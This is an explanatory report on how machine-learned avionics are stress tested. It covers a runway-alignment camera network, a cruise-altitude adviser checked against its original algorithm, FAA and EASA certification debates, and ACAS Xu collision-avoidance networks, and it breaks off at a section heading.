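# Stress testing machine-learned avionics from the component to the aircraft

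## How aircraft software is tested, and what changes when a component is learned

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft, such as navigation, displays, flight management and automatic flight control. Programmers have traditionally written avionics software by hand from documented requirements. Some newer functions instead use a machine-learned model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a training algorithm has adjusted until it reproduces a large set of examples. Companies and researchers have built such models to find a runway in a camera picture, suggest a cruise altitude to the pilot and warn of a collision. Stress testing a function of this kind means deliberately looking for conditions in which it is likely to go wrong, rather than sampling ordinary use. One round of such testing is not enough, because a model that does well on its own test data can still cause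 problems once engineers connect it to sensors, other equipment, a crew and a moving aircraft.

### One landing system at three levels

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical design that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, where an input filter rejects abnormal pictures. A neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units, or neurons, joined by adjustable weights) then uses the remaining pictures to compute d, the sideways distance from the centreline, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. The flight management system (FMS), a computer that works out the path to follow, uses the three pairs of numbers to choose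 a correction, which the autopilot carries out.

Engineers can test this design at three levels. At item level they test one bounded piece of hardware or software, such as the network with its filter on its own processor. At system level they test all the items that together perform a function, in this case steering, from the cameras to the autopilot. At aircraft level they test the whole aircraft, including its tyres and brakes, together with the crosswind and a pilot who may or may not override. This report calls the steering command an aircraft-level interface, meaning a signal through which a function affects the rest of the aircraft or its crew.

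Different documents govern the levels. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of aircraft and systems, while DO-178C covers software, DO-254 covers electronic hardware and ARP4761A covers safety assessment methods. ARP4754B is a recommended practice with no legal force of its own, but regulators rely on it. In *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the previous edition as a basis for development assurance.

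Each level's requirements are derived from those of the level above. An aircraft must be steered to stay on the runway, and to steer it, its position must be measured. Paul and colleagues therefore require the perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's, and one level lower they require the network to compute that angle whenever it receives a filtered image. In ordinary software, the next requirement down would describe the calculation in enough detail for a programmer to code it. Paul and colleagues leave the calculation unspecified, and their lowest requirement is that the training data include all known variations of the input that can affect the output, apart from those an attacker might craft.

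Engineers verify the system from the bottom up. They check the trained model, then the item on its flight processor, then the integrated items, and then the aircraft, each against the requirements for its level.

How strict the testing has to be depends on what could go wrong. A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft or its occupants and to which one or more failures contribute, taking into account weather and other adverse circumstances. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has engineers look for failure conditions at airplane, system and equipment level. For the landing system, Paul and colleagues put two at the top: loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering. Failure conditions fall into five classes of severity: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The reference article *AC 25.1309-1* explains catastrophic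 as several deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. The more severe the class, the rarer the condition must be, and a catastrophic condition must be rarer than any affordable number of test hours could demonstrate.

Severity also sets the development assurance level, or DAL, a grade from A (strictest) to E. Paul and colleagues treat both steering failures as catastrophic and so assign DAL A; an earlier example of theirs, with minor consequences, had DAL D. Since both scales have five steps in the same order, B corresponds to hazardous, C to major and E to no safety effect. A DAL specifies how rigorously and how independently people must develop and check a function. It does not specify a failure rate, on the reasoning that design errors have none that anyone could look up.

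### Why one test can cover a whole network

Testing under DO-178C starts from the requirements. The FMS in the example must announce a failure when its three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. A tester checks that it makes no announcement after nine cycles of disagreement and that it announces a failure after ten. Robustness tests cover abnormal conditions, such as an input that drops out at the seventh cycle or a distance greater than the width of any runway.

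Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have run. A tool records which statements ran and, for more critical software, whether every decision came out both true and false. If the tests miss some code, this suggests that a test or requirement is missing, or that nobody asked for the code. The method works because programmers put different behaviour into different branches. If the FMS handled a left-hand offset wrongly, the fault would probably be in its own branch, and the coverage report would show whether any test had run that branch.

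A neural network has no such branches. Take one much smaller than any real one, with a single input x, the apparent sideways offset in metres, positive to the right. Two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

and the output is

d = h₁ + v·h₂.

With the weight v = −1, d equals x on both sides of the centreline, so the network is correct everywhere. Suppose training has left v = +1 instead. The program is a short loop that multiplies by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero and moves to the next neuron, then adds up the results. In a test at x = 2, the first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 0, so d = 2, which is correct. The test passes with 100 per cent coverage, because every statement has run and the code's only decision, whether the result is negative, has come out both ways, once for each neuron. At x = −2 the network also returns +2. The aircraft is left of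 the centreline but the network places it to the right, so the autopilot steers further left. A second test at x = −2 would reveal the fault but would not raise the coverage figure, so a tester relying on that figure would have no reason to run it.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer make the same point about real networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach full coverage. The fault in the tiny network was in one weight, which the program treats as data. The layer sizes that Paul and colleagues give imply that their network has about 2,300 weights and biases. It receives 128 pixel values at a time, so even with only 256 shades per pixel there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible pictures.

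Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) identified this difficulty in *AFE 87*, a report by manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, noting that existing assurance depends on explicitly specified behaviour and on traceability down to source code. A committee then examined the existing standards one by one in SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It has been writing a new standard for learned components with EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. In an August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee still listed the new standard as work in progress and aimed to publish it in June 2026. The page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group concerned, gave 31 December 2026.

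### The learned component and its domain

If covering the code proves so little, testers have to measure coverage of something else, usually the range of conditions in which the function must work. Most of the vocabulary comes from *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on models that stay fixed in service. A learned component is an item made up of one or more trained models, in hardware or software, and the routines that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. Standards call it a machine learning constituent or machine learnt component. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the inputs and conditions for which the component or the model is designed.

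Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, derive an ODD the way engineers derive requirements, by allocating part of the aircraft's operating conditions to each lower level. Their example is a component used during takeoff, for Mach numbers (speeds relative to that of sound) from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Few takeoffs happen below sea level, so the developers have too little data there and restrict the model inside the component to altitudes of zero and above. The component must still handle altitudes below zero without the model, for instance by switching to another function, and a test of the model alone would not cover those conditions.

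Generalisation means performing as required on inputs from the ODD that developers did not use in development. Agogino and colleagues express it through the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's performance over all the inputs it will meet in use and its performance on the training data. Nobody can measure performance on inputs that have not yet occurred, so developers estimate it on a held-back test set. The estimate is valid only if the test examples are independent of the training examples and come from the same distribution, and even then it applies only to that distribution. The training and test images for the runway network all came from one runway in a flight simulator, so a low test error is good evidence about that runway in that simulator but almost no evidence about a wet runway at another airport.

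Robustness has a less settled meaning. Agogino and colleagues at NASA collected several related definitions. For models that output a number, one definition requires that a bounded change in the input cause only a bounded change in the output; for models that choose a class, it requires that the class stay the same. A second document calls much the same property stability. A third defines robustness as keeping a level of performance under all foreseeable operating conditions, including inputs at the limits of the domain and inputs crafted to deceive the system. In conventional software engineering, the word means correct operation despite abnormal inputs. Agogino and colleagues call a model robust if it keeps its intended behaviour when its input is perturbed or varies within stated bounds, and this report does the same. A claim of robustness is of little use unless the tester states the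 perturbation and its bound. For example, a camera network could hold its output steady under faint pixel noise, and so meet the bounded-change definition, but still fail at dusk, which is a foreseeable operating condition.

A good test set also has to include data from different parts of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues sort operating data into categories for this purpose, and Agogino and colleagues add another category, the singularity. The examples in the table below come from the takeoff model, except the last, which is an added illustration.

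| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | A wrong value that a data-handling error has placed inside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, scaled by mistake to 2,000 ft |
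| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air, with no temperature in the ODD |
| Singularity | Inside the ODD, at a point where the model need not be robust | The exact speed at which the required advice switches from one setting to another |

How an input is categorized depends on the level at which it is assessed. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component around it. Some combinations of extreme values are also impossible. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, for example, lies outside the operational design domain (ODD) because no airport has a runway that high.

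Inliers and novelties are the hard cases for a tester. If an altitude of 20,000 feet is corrupted to 2,000, the error can't be detected from the value alone because 2,000 is also a valid input, so the model returns a setting that is wrong for the aircraft's actual altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with one from a dissimilar source. Novelties are harder still. If the component could detect the unusual air temperature, they argue, temperature would already be an ODD parameter and the input would not be a novelty. A run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the component in operation, may therefore catch only the effect, and only when the output leaves its permitted range. A tester who samples the ODD as written, however densely, will never vary the missing parameter. Novelties turn up in simulations and flights where the weather varies even if the ODD does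 not list it.

### The behaviour that stress tests look for

A learned component can do harm even when nothing has broken. Paul and colleagues observe that a network can work exactly as built and still produce an incorrect output on an ordinary but previously unseen input, and they count this as a failure condition of the component. Such errors are a form of anomalous behaviour, which covers anything that is unintended or breaches a requirement, whether or not a part has failed. Avionics testers look for seven kinds of anomalous behaviour, which differ in how much of the aircraft must be present to observe them.

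The plainest failure is a large error inside the ODD. Paul and colleagues examined a runway network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together. Its squared-error loss on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. Anyone with a labelled test set can see this at item level, provided they break the results down by condition, since a single average over all the images would have obscured the difference.

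A small change in the input can also cause a large change in the output. If the picture is slightly tilted, stretched or noisy, the network can output a different position for an aircraft that has not moved. This too is visible at item level, but an ordinary test set may not show it because each image is scored separately. The tester needs to compare outputs for the same scene before and after a controlled disturbance. For small enough networks, a mathematical proof can cover every disturbance within a stated bound around a given image.

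A model's output can look plausible even when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained and tested. The runway network's images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, but the proposed aircraft also has cameras on the nose and left wing. A network trained only on right-wing images would still return two reasonable-looking numbers for a left-wing image, with no indication that they were worthless. Testers can provoke this failure at item level by deliberately supplying such images, but they need the installed cameras, with their dirt, ageing and recalibration, to learn which unusual images an aircraft will actually produce. The input filter is a defence, but if it rejects the images from all three cameras at once, the FMS has no position, and in this design loss of steering is as catastrophic as wrong steering.

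Moving the model to flight hardware can change it. Developers train the model on powerful computers and then convert it for a small certified processor, and they may remove unused connections or rewrite the program in another language. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of subtle discrepancies between the two environments. For example, if the flight processor stores weights in steps of 1/16, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0, and the input it multiplies no longer has any effect. Item-level tests can reveal this behaviour, but only on the target hardware, so Agogino and colleagues want the converted model tested again for both generalisation and robustness.

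Some errors are harmful because they persist. Two networks might each be badly wrong on 20 frames in 1,000. If the first network's bad frames are scattered, they will barely affect an FMS that smooths its inputs. The second network might get all 20 wrong in a row because of a shadow across the runway. Testing on shuffled frames would not distinguish the two networks, but playing recordings in order reveals the difference at item level. The effect on the aircraft depends on rules elsewhere in the system. Under the FMS's ten-cycle rule, for example, a disagreement that lasts nine cycles goes unannounced, as does an error of any length on which the three perception units agree.

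Mismatches at an interface appear first at system level, because each item on its own may meet every one of its requirements. They come in a few familiar forms:

- Units. A nose angle of 3 degrees is 0.052 radians. If the network sends radians and the FMS reads degrees, the aircraft appears almost perfectly aligned, and no range check would reject the value.
- Timing. At 60 metres per second, with the nose 3 degrees off, a result that arrives a fifth of a second late describes a position 12 metres back along the runway and about 0.6 metres to one side.
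- Validity flags. When the filter rejects a picture, the perception unit might send zeros with a flag marking them invalid. In this system d = 0 and θ = 0 also mean that the aircraft is exactly on the centreline. An FMS that ignores the flag will hold its course.

Programmers of conventional avionics make these mistakes too, but they are harder to notice with a learned component because it usually gives a plausible answer even when its input is wrong.

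The last kind needs the aircraft itself, real or simulated, because it arises only when the output changes the aircraft's motion and so the next picture. Tests that include this loop are closed-loop tests. A simplified case shows what they can find. Let e be the true offset and suppose the network reports e + ε, where ε is its error. In each cycle the autopilot removes a fraction k of the reported offset, so that

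e(next) = e − k(e + ε) = (1 − k)e − kε.

If the errors stay below some limit E and k lies between 0 and 1, the offset settles to no more than E. Feedback keeps the errors from building up, and scattered errors partly cancel. But the error can also depend on the aircraft's position. If ε = −1.2e and k = 0.5, the equation becomes e(next) = 1.1e, and the offset grows by a tenth in every cycle. An aircraft that starts 0.1 metres from the centreline is 0.38 metres away after 14 cycles. The network's error has meanwhile risen from 0.12 to 0.46 metres, so a test with a tolerance of half a metre would have passed every image while the aircraft steadily left the centreline. In such a loop, the size of the errors matters less than whether they push the aircraft towards the centreline or away from it, and a score computed image by image does not measure this.

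## A cruise-altitude adviser: testing a small network against a known algorithm

Every test image for the runway network has to come from a camera or a simulator, with a record of the aircraft's true position. Testing is much easier when the learned component replaces a calculation that engineers can already do. One such component is the Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function developed by Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer. It suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing.

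The best cruising altitude changes during a flight. Thin air reduces drag, but a heavy aircraft needs denser air to fly efficiently, so the best altitude rises as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Wind and temperature also affect it. An algorithm can find the best altitude by comparing the fuel needed at many altitudes, but this takes a lot of computation for an onboard computer that must also run other tasks.

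### What Collins and the FAA have disclosed

Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the function is assigned DAL D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. Another Collins engineer, Kyle Ford, told a business aviation conference that the altitude advice "wasn't a new capability" and that the company wanted to test the certification path. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), he said this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA.

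Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle how an applicant will meet the rules when a design is too new for existing guidance. The issue paper, project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA did not lower the level of assurance it required for the network, even though the network was a small part of a larger piece of software.

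These accounts omit much that a tester would want to know, including the network's inputs, its size, the amount of training data, the accuracy it had to reach and the errors Collins measured. Neither Collins nor the FAA appears to have published these details elsewhere. The accounts also do not name an aircraft that carries the function. An issue paper establishes how a manufacturer may show compliance, but it does not approve an installation.

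Collins's general approach is better documented. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) plotted possible aviation uses of machine learning by complexity and criticality. An "optimal flight level" function, presumably the same one, was low on both. Cofer noted that such functions don't need machine learning, since alternatives exist, and that its benefit is to save memory or computing time. He also thought engineers might be able to demonstrate the absence of unintended functions in such cases, and listed several techniques for doing so. An invented adviser can show how these techniques work. It has four inputs (aircraft weight, wind, air temperature and distance to go) and one output, the best altitude in feet.

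### The old algorithm as test oracle

A test oracle is the means of deciding whether an output is correct. Here the tester can use the algorithm that the network replaces as the oracle. The tester picks a set of inputs, runs both programs and subtracts one altitude from the other. The algorithm is slow, but the tester can run it on the ground for as long as necessary, on any combination of inputs.

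Because the network has only four inputs, the tester can cover the whole ODD at high resolution, which Cofer calls input coverage testing. Taking 100 evenly spaced values of each input, including both ends of its range, gives 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations, including every corner case. At a millisecond per comparison, testing them all takes about 28 hours. Because the network does not change after training, it always gives the same output for the same input, as Ford emphasised, so one test at each point is enough. The tester can also store the algorithm's answers and repeat all the tests on the flight processor, where rounding might have altered the model.

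Testing time depends heavily on the number of inputs. With eight inputs instead of four, testing at the same resolution would take more than 300,000 years. Cofer therefore limits the approach to networks with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, and excludes images.

An oracle of this kind measures only agreement with the algorithm. If the algorithm uses the wrong drag figures for a newer wing, the network will have learned the same mistake from its training data and will pass every comparison. Someone still has to validate the algorithm against flight data or the manufacturer's performance tables. The tester also needs a tolerance, and one set in feet can mislead. Suppose conventional code rounds the network's output to the nearest available level and the choice is between 35,000 and 37,000 feet. If the algorithm gives 36,010 feet and the network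 35,990, a 20-foot difference in output becomes a 2,000-foot difference in the advice. Yet the two levels must need almost the same fuel, because the best altitude lies about midway between them. It would make more sense to have the algorithm compute the fuel needed at both levels and to limit how much extra fuel the network's choice would use.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose two candidate networks are each compared with the algorithm in 10,000 cases. Network A is wrong by 100 feet every time. Network B is wrong by 20 feet in 9,990 cases, but in the other ten it recommends an altitude 6,000 feet too high.

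| | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100 ft | 100 ft | 100 ft |
| Network B | 26 ft | 191 ft | 6,000 ft |

B looks almost four times as good as A when judged by mean error. A does better on root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors because it squares them before averaging. But even from a root-mean-square error of 191 feet, a reader wouldn't expect a 6,000-foot mistake, which is visible only in the maximum error.

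The location of the ten bad cases also matters. If they all involve a heavy aircraft in hot air, a crew that takes off heavy on a hot day may get bad advice for an hour, while most other crews never get any. If that region fills a thousandth of the input range, 1,000 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. The grid of 100 million points would put about 100,000 inside it, provided the region is a compact block and not a sliver thinner than the grid spacing.

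### Between the sample points

Even a dense grid leaves gaps, so it could still miss slivers. Testers can then try a second grid, shifted by half a step in every input so that its points lie as far as possible from those of the first. If the developers trained the network on the first grid, these are also the points where the training data helped least. Similar errors on both grids are good evidence that the network generalises, although they don't prove it.

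A proof needs a limit on how fast the outputs can change. Consider weight alone, with the other inputs held constant. Let N(x) be the network's altitude at weight x and A(x) the algorithm's. Suppose that

- the tests are a distance h apart and none shows an error greater than δ;
- the network's output changes by at most L_N feet per tonne, and the algorithm's by at most L_A.

No weight is more than h/2 from a tested one, and over that distance the two outputs can drift apart by at most (L_N + L_A)·h/2. So everywhere in the range

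|N(x) − A(x)| ≤ δ + (L_N + L_A)·h/2.

With tests every 0.2 tonnes, a largest observed error of 60 feet, and slopes of at most 800 and 400 feet per tonne, the error limit is 60 + 1,200 × 0.1 = 180 feet. A 6,000-foot spike between two tests would need a slope of about 60,000 feet per tonne, which the slope limit rules out. If all four inputs vary and each can add the same 120 feet, the error limit rises to 60 + 4 × 120 = 540 feet, and the tester may need a finer grid. Cofer's list includes this kind of gradient analysis. L_N is hard to find because quick methods of bounding a network's slope often give a figure far above the true one, which makes the error limit too loose to use.

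Cofer also suggests input quantisation, which avoids the slope problem. The software rounds each input to the nearest grid value before passing it to the network, so the network receives only tested inputs. Rounding moves the weight by at most 0.1 tonnes, which changes the correct altitude by at most 40 feet. Counting only the rounding of weight, the total error is then at most 60 + 40 = 100 feet. A table of 100 million stored answers would then do the same job, but it would need at least 100 megabytes, whereas a small network needs a few kilobytes.

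### What the pilot has to catch

None of these tests involves the rest of the aircraft. If a crew enters a weight that is 10 tonnes too low, the correct altitude for that weight is 4,000 feet too high for the real aircraft, at 400 feet per tonne, yet the network's output still matches the algorithm's exactly. Stale wind data would cause a similar error. A system-level test would connect the adviser to the real source of its inputs and corrupt them one at a time.

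At aircraft level, the pilot sees the recommendation as a number on a display, and the DAL D classification relies on the pilot to reject a bad one. A pilot should easily reject a recommendation above the aircraft's maximum altitude, but one that is 2,000 feet off is much harder to notice. An error of that size mostly wastes fuel. A simulator trial could test this defence by giving crews occasional wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no such trial for RCL.

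### The FAA's six characteristics

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has set out six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and then show that the deployed system meets them. The published list defines the characteristics but includes no tests. The tests in the right-hand column apply the definitions to the invented adviser.

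| Characteristic | Definition | Test it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Compare network and algorithm at every point in the data set and report the mean and maximum difference |
| Behaviour | The model's output, both inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Sweep each input through its range, then beyond it, and check that the crew gets no advice based on invalid inputs |
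| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Draw new inputs in the proportions that real flights produce and average the errors |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | State how far the true error could lie above the measured one, and with what probability |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when an input is perturbed | Change the weight by 0.1 tonnes at each grid point and record the largest jump |
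| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values by the modelling data | Divide the ODD into cells and look for empty ones |

Precision and expected error are easy to confuse. A network that had memorised its data would have perfect precision but might still have a high expected error, which measures how badly it does on new inputs. Neither measure captures the largest error, so Network B could pass if an applicant limited only the expected error. The applicant would need a separate limit on the maximum error to reject it.

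The FAA also defines "unintended behaviour" more narrowly than usual, as outputs for inputs outside the ODD. Network B's 6,000-foot errors occur inside the ODD, so they would count as intended behaviour with poor precision. Cofer, by contrast, counts wrong outputs between training points, and large jumps after small disturbances, as unintended behaviours. Both kinds are anomalous behaviour as this report uses the term, but a manufacturer that promises the FAA "no unintended behaviour" might be promising less than a reader would assume.

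Completeness is unusually easy to achieve for an adviser with an oracle, because the developers can generate any missing example. Recorded flights, by contrast, would cluster around common weights and routes. Pham (2025), the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, warns in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* that oversampling one part of the domain can shift a model or bias an analysis.

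### EASA's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, started from general guidance instead of a single project. Its Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, covers two levels of application: Level 1, where the system assists a human, and Level 2, where human and system work as a team. A cruise adviser would presumably belong to Level 1. The central idea is learning assurance, meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and generalises well and is robust enough. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the paper, applicants must, among other things:

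- define suitable performance measures and check the model against them on independent data that reflect operation (objectives LM-02 and LM-05);
- give quantifiable bounds on generalisation (LM-04);
- show that converting the trained model for the aircraft has not degraded its behaviour (LM-06);
- set requirements for the quality of the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them (DM-07 and DM-08).

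EASA also expects the model to be robust to small disturbances, noise and adverse conditions. Most of this overlaps with the FAA's characteristics. EASA's data quality includes the FAA's data completeness, and its generalisation objective covers roughly what the FAA splits into expected error and level of confidence. But EASA also wants three things that have no counterpart among the FAA's six characteristics: a record of how the developers produced each version of the model, explanations that engineers and pilots can understand, and recorded data for investigating incidents.

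The generalisation objective is usually the hardest to meet, and the statistical bounds that applicants might use for it have their own problems. But for a four-input adviser, the grid and the slope limit provide a bound without any assumption about which inputs are likely. Applicants can also prove properties that need no oracle. Cofer describes ForMuLA, a joint project by Collins and EASA that applied formal methods (mathematical proof by computer) to a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. The researchers checked stability, robustness and monotonicity (whether the output always moves in the expected direction). The equivalent of monotonicity for the adviser would be that, in still air, a lighter aircraft never gets a lower recommended altitude.

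EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting the agency's objectives. EASA lists the consortium members as Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. For the project's task on data, the EASA report on MLEAP proposes a selection grid to help developers choose methods for checking that a data set is complete and representative, including corner cases. On generalisation and robustness, Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project investigated how to demonstrate the bounds that LM-04 requires and whether existing verification tools are practical. The project is therefore a source of candidate methods, but it sets no pass mark that a tester could apply to the adviser.

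### Judging the process or the finished model

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee wants its new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to serve both regulators. The draft covers the whole development of a learned component, from requirements and data management through training to verification and installation in hardware or software. The first issue applies only to models that developers train offline on labelled examples and that do not change in service. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for anything stricter than DAL C. The cruise adviser is well within these limits, but the runway system is excluded because it is DAL A. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA has said that it will initially accept no components that include items at those levels.

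The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers work rather than on the model that ends up in the aircraft. In slides that carry a disclaimer that they offer only an engineering perspective, Pham argues that an item's requirements come from the system level and do not depend on how the developer builds it, so its verification should not depend on that either. Ford, whose company had to satisfy the FAA, agrees. He told the conference that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it is a neural network or conventional software.

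The committee replies that a controlled process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that its objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases. It also rejects the idea that it neglects the product, since under the draft too, requirements on performance and data quality come from the system level, and a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Still, the draft emphasises process, as its title shows. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gives the title of the version sent out for comment as "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI".

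The cruise adviser supports the FAA's side. An outside tester with the finished network, the algorithm and a day or two of computing time could establish the network's accuracy without knowing how it was trained. Process evidence alone could not establish this, because two training runs that follow identical procedures but start from different random weights can produce different networks, and only one of them may have Network B's bad corner.

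But this case is also the most favourable one for testing the product. A camera network has no known algorithm to supply the right answers, and a dense grid of test points can't cover its possible inputs. Confidence then depends heavily on whether the images represent real operations, whether their labels are right, and whether the developers kept the test images separate from the training images. Nobody can determine any of this from the finished weights. The success of RCL is therefore weak evidence that product tests would be enough for the functions that most need machine learning.

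In practice the two positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pham's slides also include a requirement that applicants demonstrate software development assurance at item, system and aircraft level. Cofer's 2023 proposal combined both kinds of evidence. At DAL D he would treat the software as a black box, test it against its requirements, and perhaps ask for the ODD, the data sets and a basic description of the network. For a simple network in a more critical role he would demand a full learning-assurance process and a justification, by proof or by extremely dense data, that the network has no unintended behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same function twice if the regulators cannot agree.

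### The position in 2026

The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development that month. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, EUROCAE's public consultation ran from August to mid-September, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. Issue 1 leaves out human factors, which is a drawback for a function whose main safeguard is a pilot. EUROCAE's working group is preparing a separate report on human factors, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It aims to finish a report with supporting information and another on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in June 2027.

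The delay matters to EASA because it wanted the standard in time for RMT.0742, its rulemaking task on requirements for AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA issued its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. By September it had not published its responses or a second proposal, which will set requirements for particular domains of aviation. In June 2026 it published a new concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, its category for advanced automation.

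EASA can approve an individual project before the rules are in place by setting special conditions for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first such formal approvals by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether EASA granted any by then.

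## Collision-avoidance networks: checking every input, then the whole encounter

ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, tells an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) when to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). It needs more inputs than the cruise adviser, which had four, and its errors can do more harm than the adviser's, which mostly wasted fuel. Researchers trained neural networks to stand in for an early version of ACAS Xu's decision table, and these networks have become a common test case for software that tries to prove facts about neural networks.

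### Why the table became 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advice in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter and scores every manoeuvre in every situation. The full table of scores takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, but it still held 120 million situations with five scores each and needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified avionics could store a table of up to about 120 megabytes.

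Seven quantities describe a situation:

- the distance to the intruder;
- the intruder's bearing, measured from the ownship's nose;
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation;
- the previous advisory.

Each of the five scores is for one advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

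One network with about 600,000 weights and biases reproduced the table in 2.4 megabytes, but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The researchers therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each of these 45 networks takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores. Together they ran slightly faster than the table. In the version that most later researchers analysed, each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons.

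Two advisories often score almost the same, so the training had to preserve the ranking of the scores as well as their values. When trained with an ordinary squared-error measure, the single network matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues then put a heavier penalty on errors that could change which advisory ranked best, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

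The table could serve as a test oracle, as the old algorithm did for the cruise adviser, but here a disagreement between the table and a network does not show which is right. The table uses the scores of the nearest stored situation, whereas a network's scores vary smoothly between stored situations. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its alert seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

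### What ten billion tests can miss

Testing 100 values of each of the five inputs gives 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations for each network. At a millisecond per test, that would take 116 days for one network and 14 years for all 45. Faster hardware would cut the time, but inputs between the sampled values would still be untested.

The distance input runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, so 100 evenly spaced values are about 614 feet apart. Any pilot would want an alert if an intruder were straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying fast towards each other. But the nearest distances on the grid are 1,227 and 1,841 feet, so none of the 10 billion tests falls inside this region of the inputs, and a network that output "clear of conflict" throughout it would pass them all. Ten billion random tests would do better, since about 250 of them should land in the region, but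 they could still miss a smaller fault within it.

For the cruise adviser, a limit on the slope of the output closed such gaps. That is harder with advisories, because the advice switches abruptly wherever two scores cross, even if each score changes gradually. Formal verification instead tries to prove a property for every input in a region at once.

### How a solver reaches a proof or a counterexample

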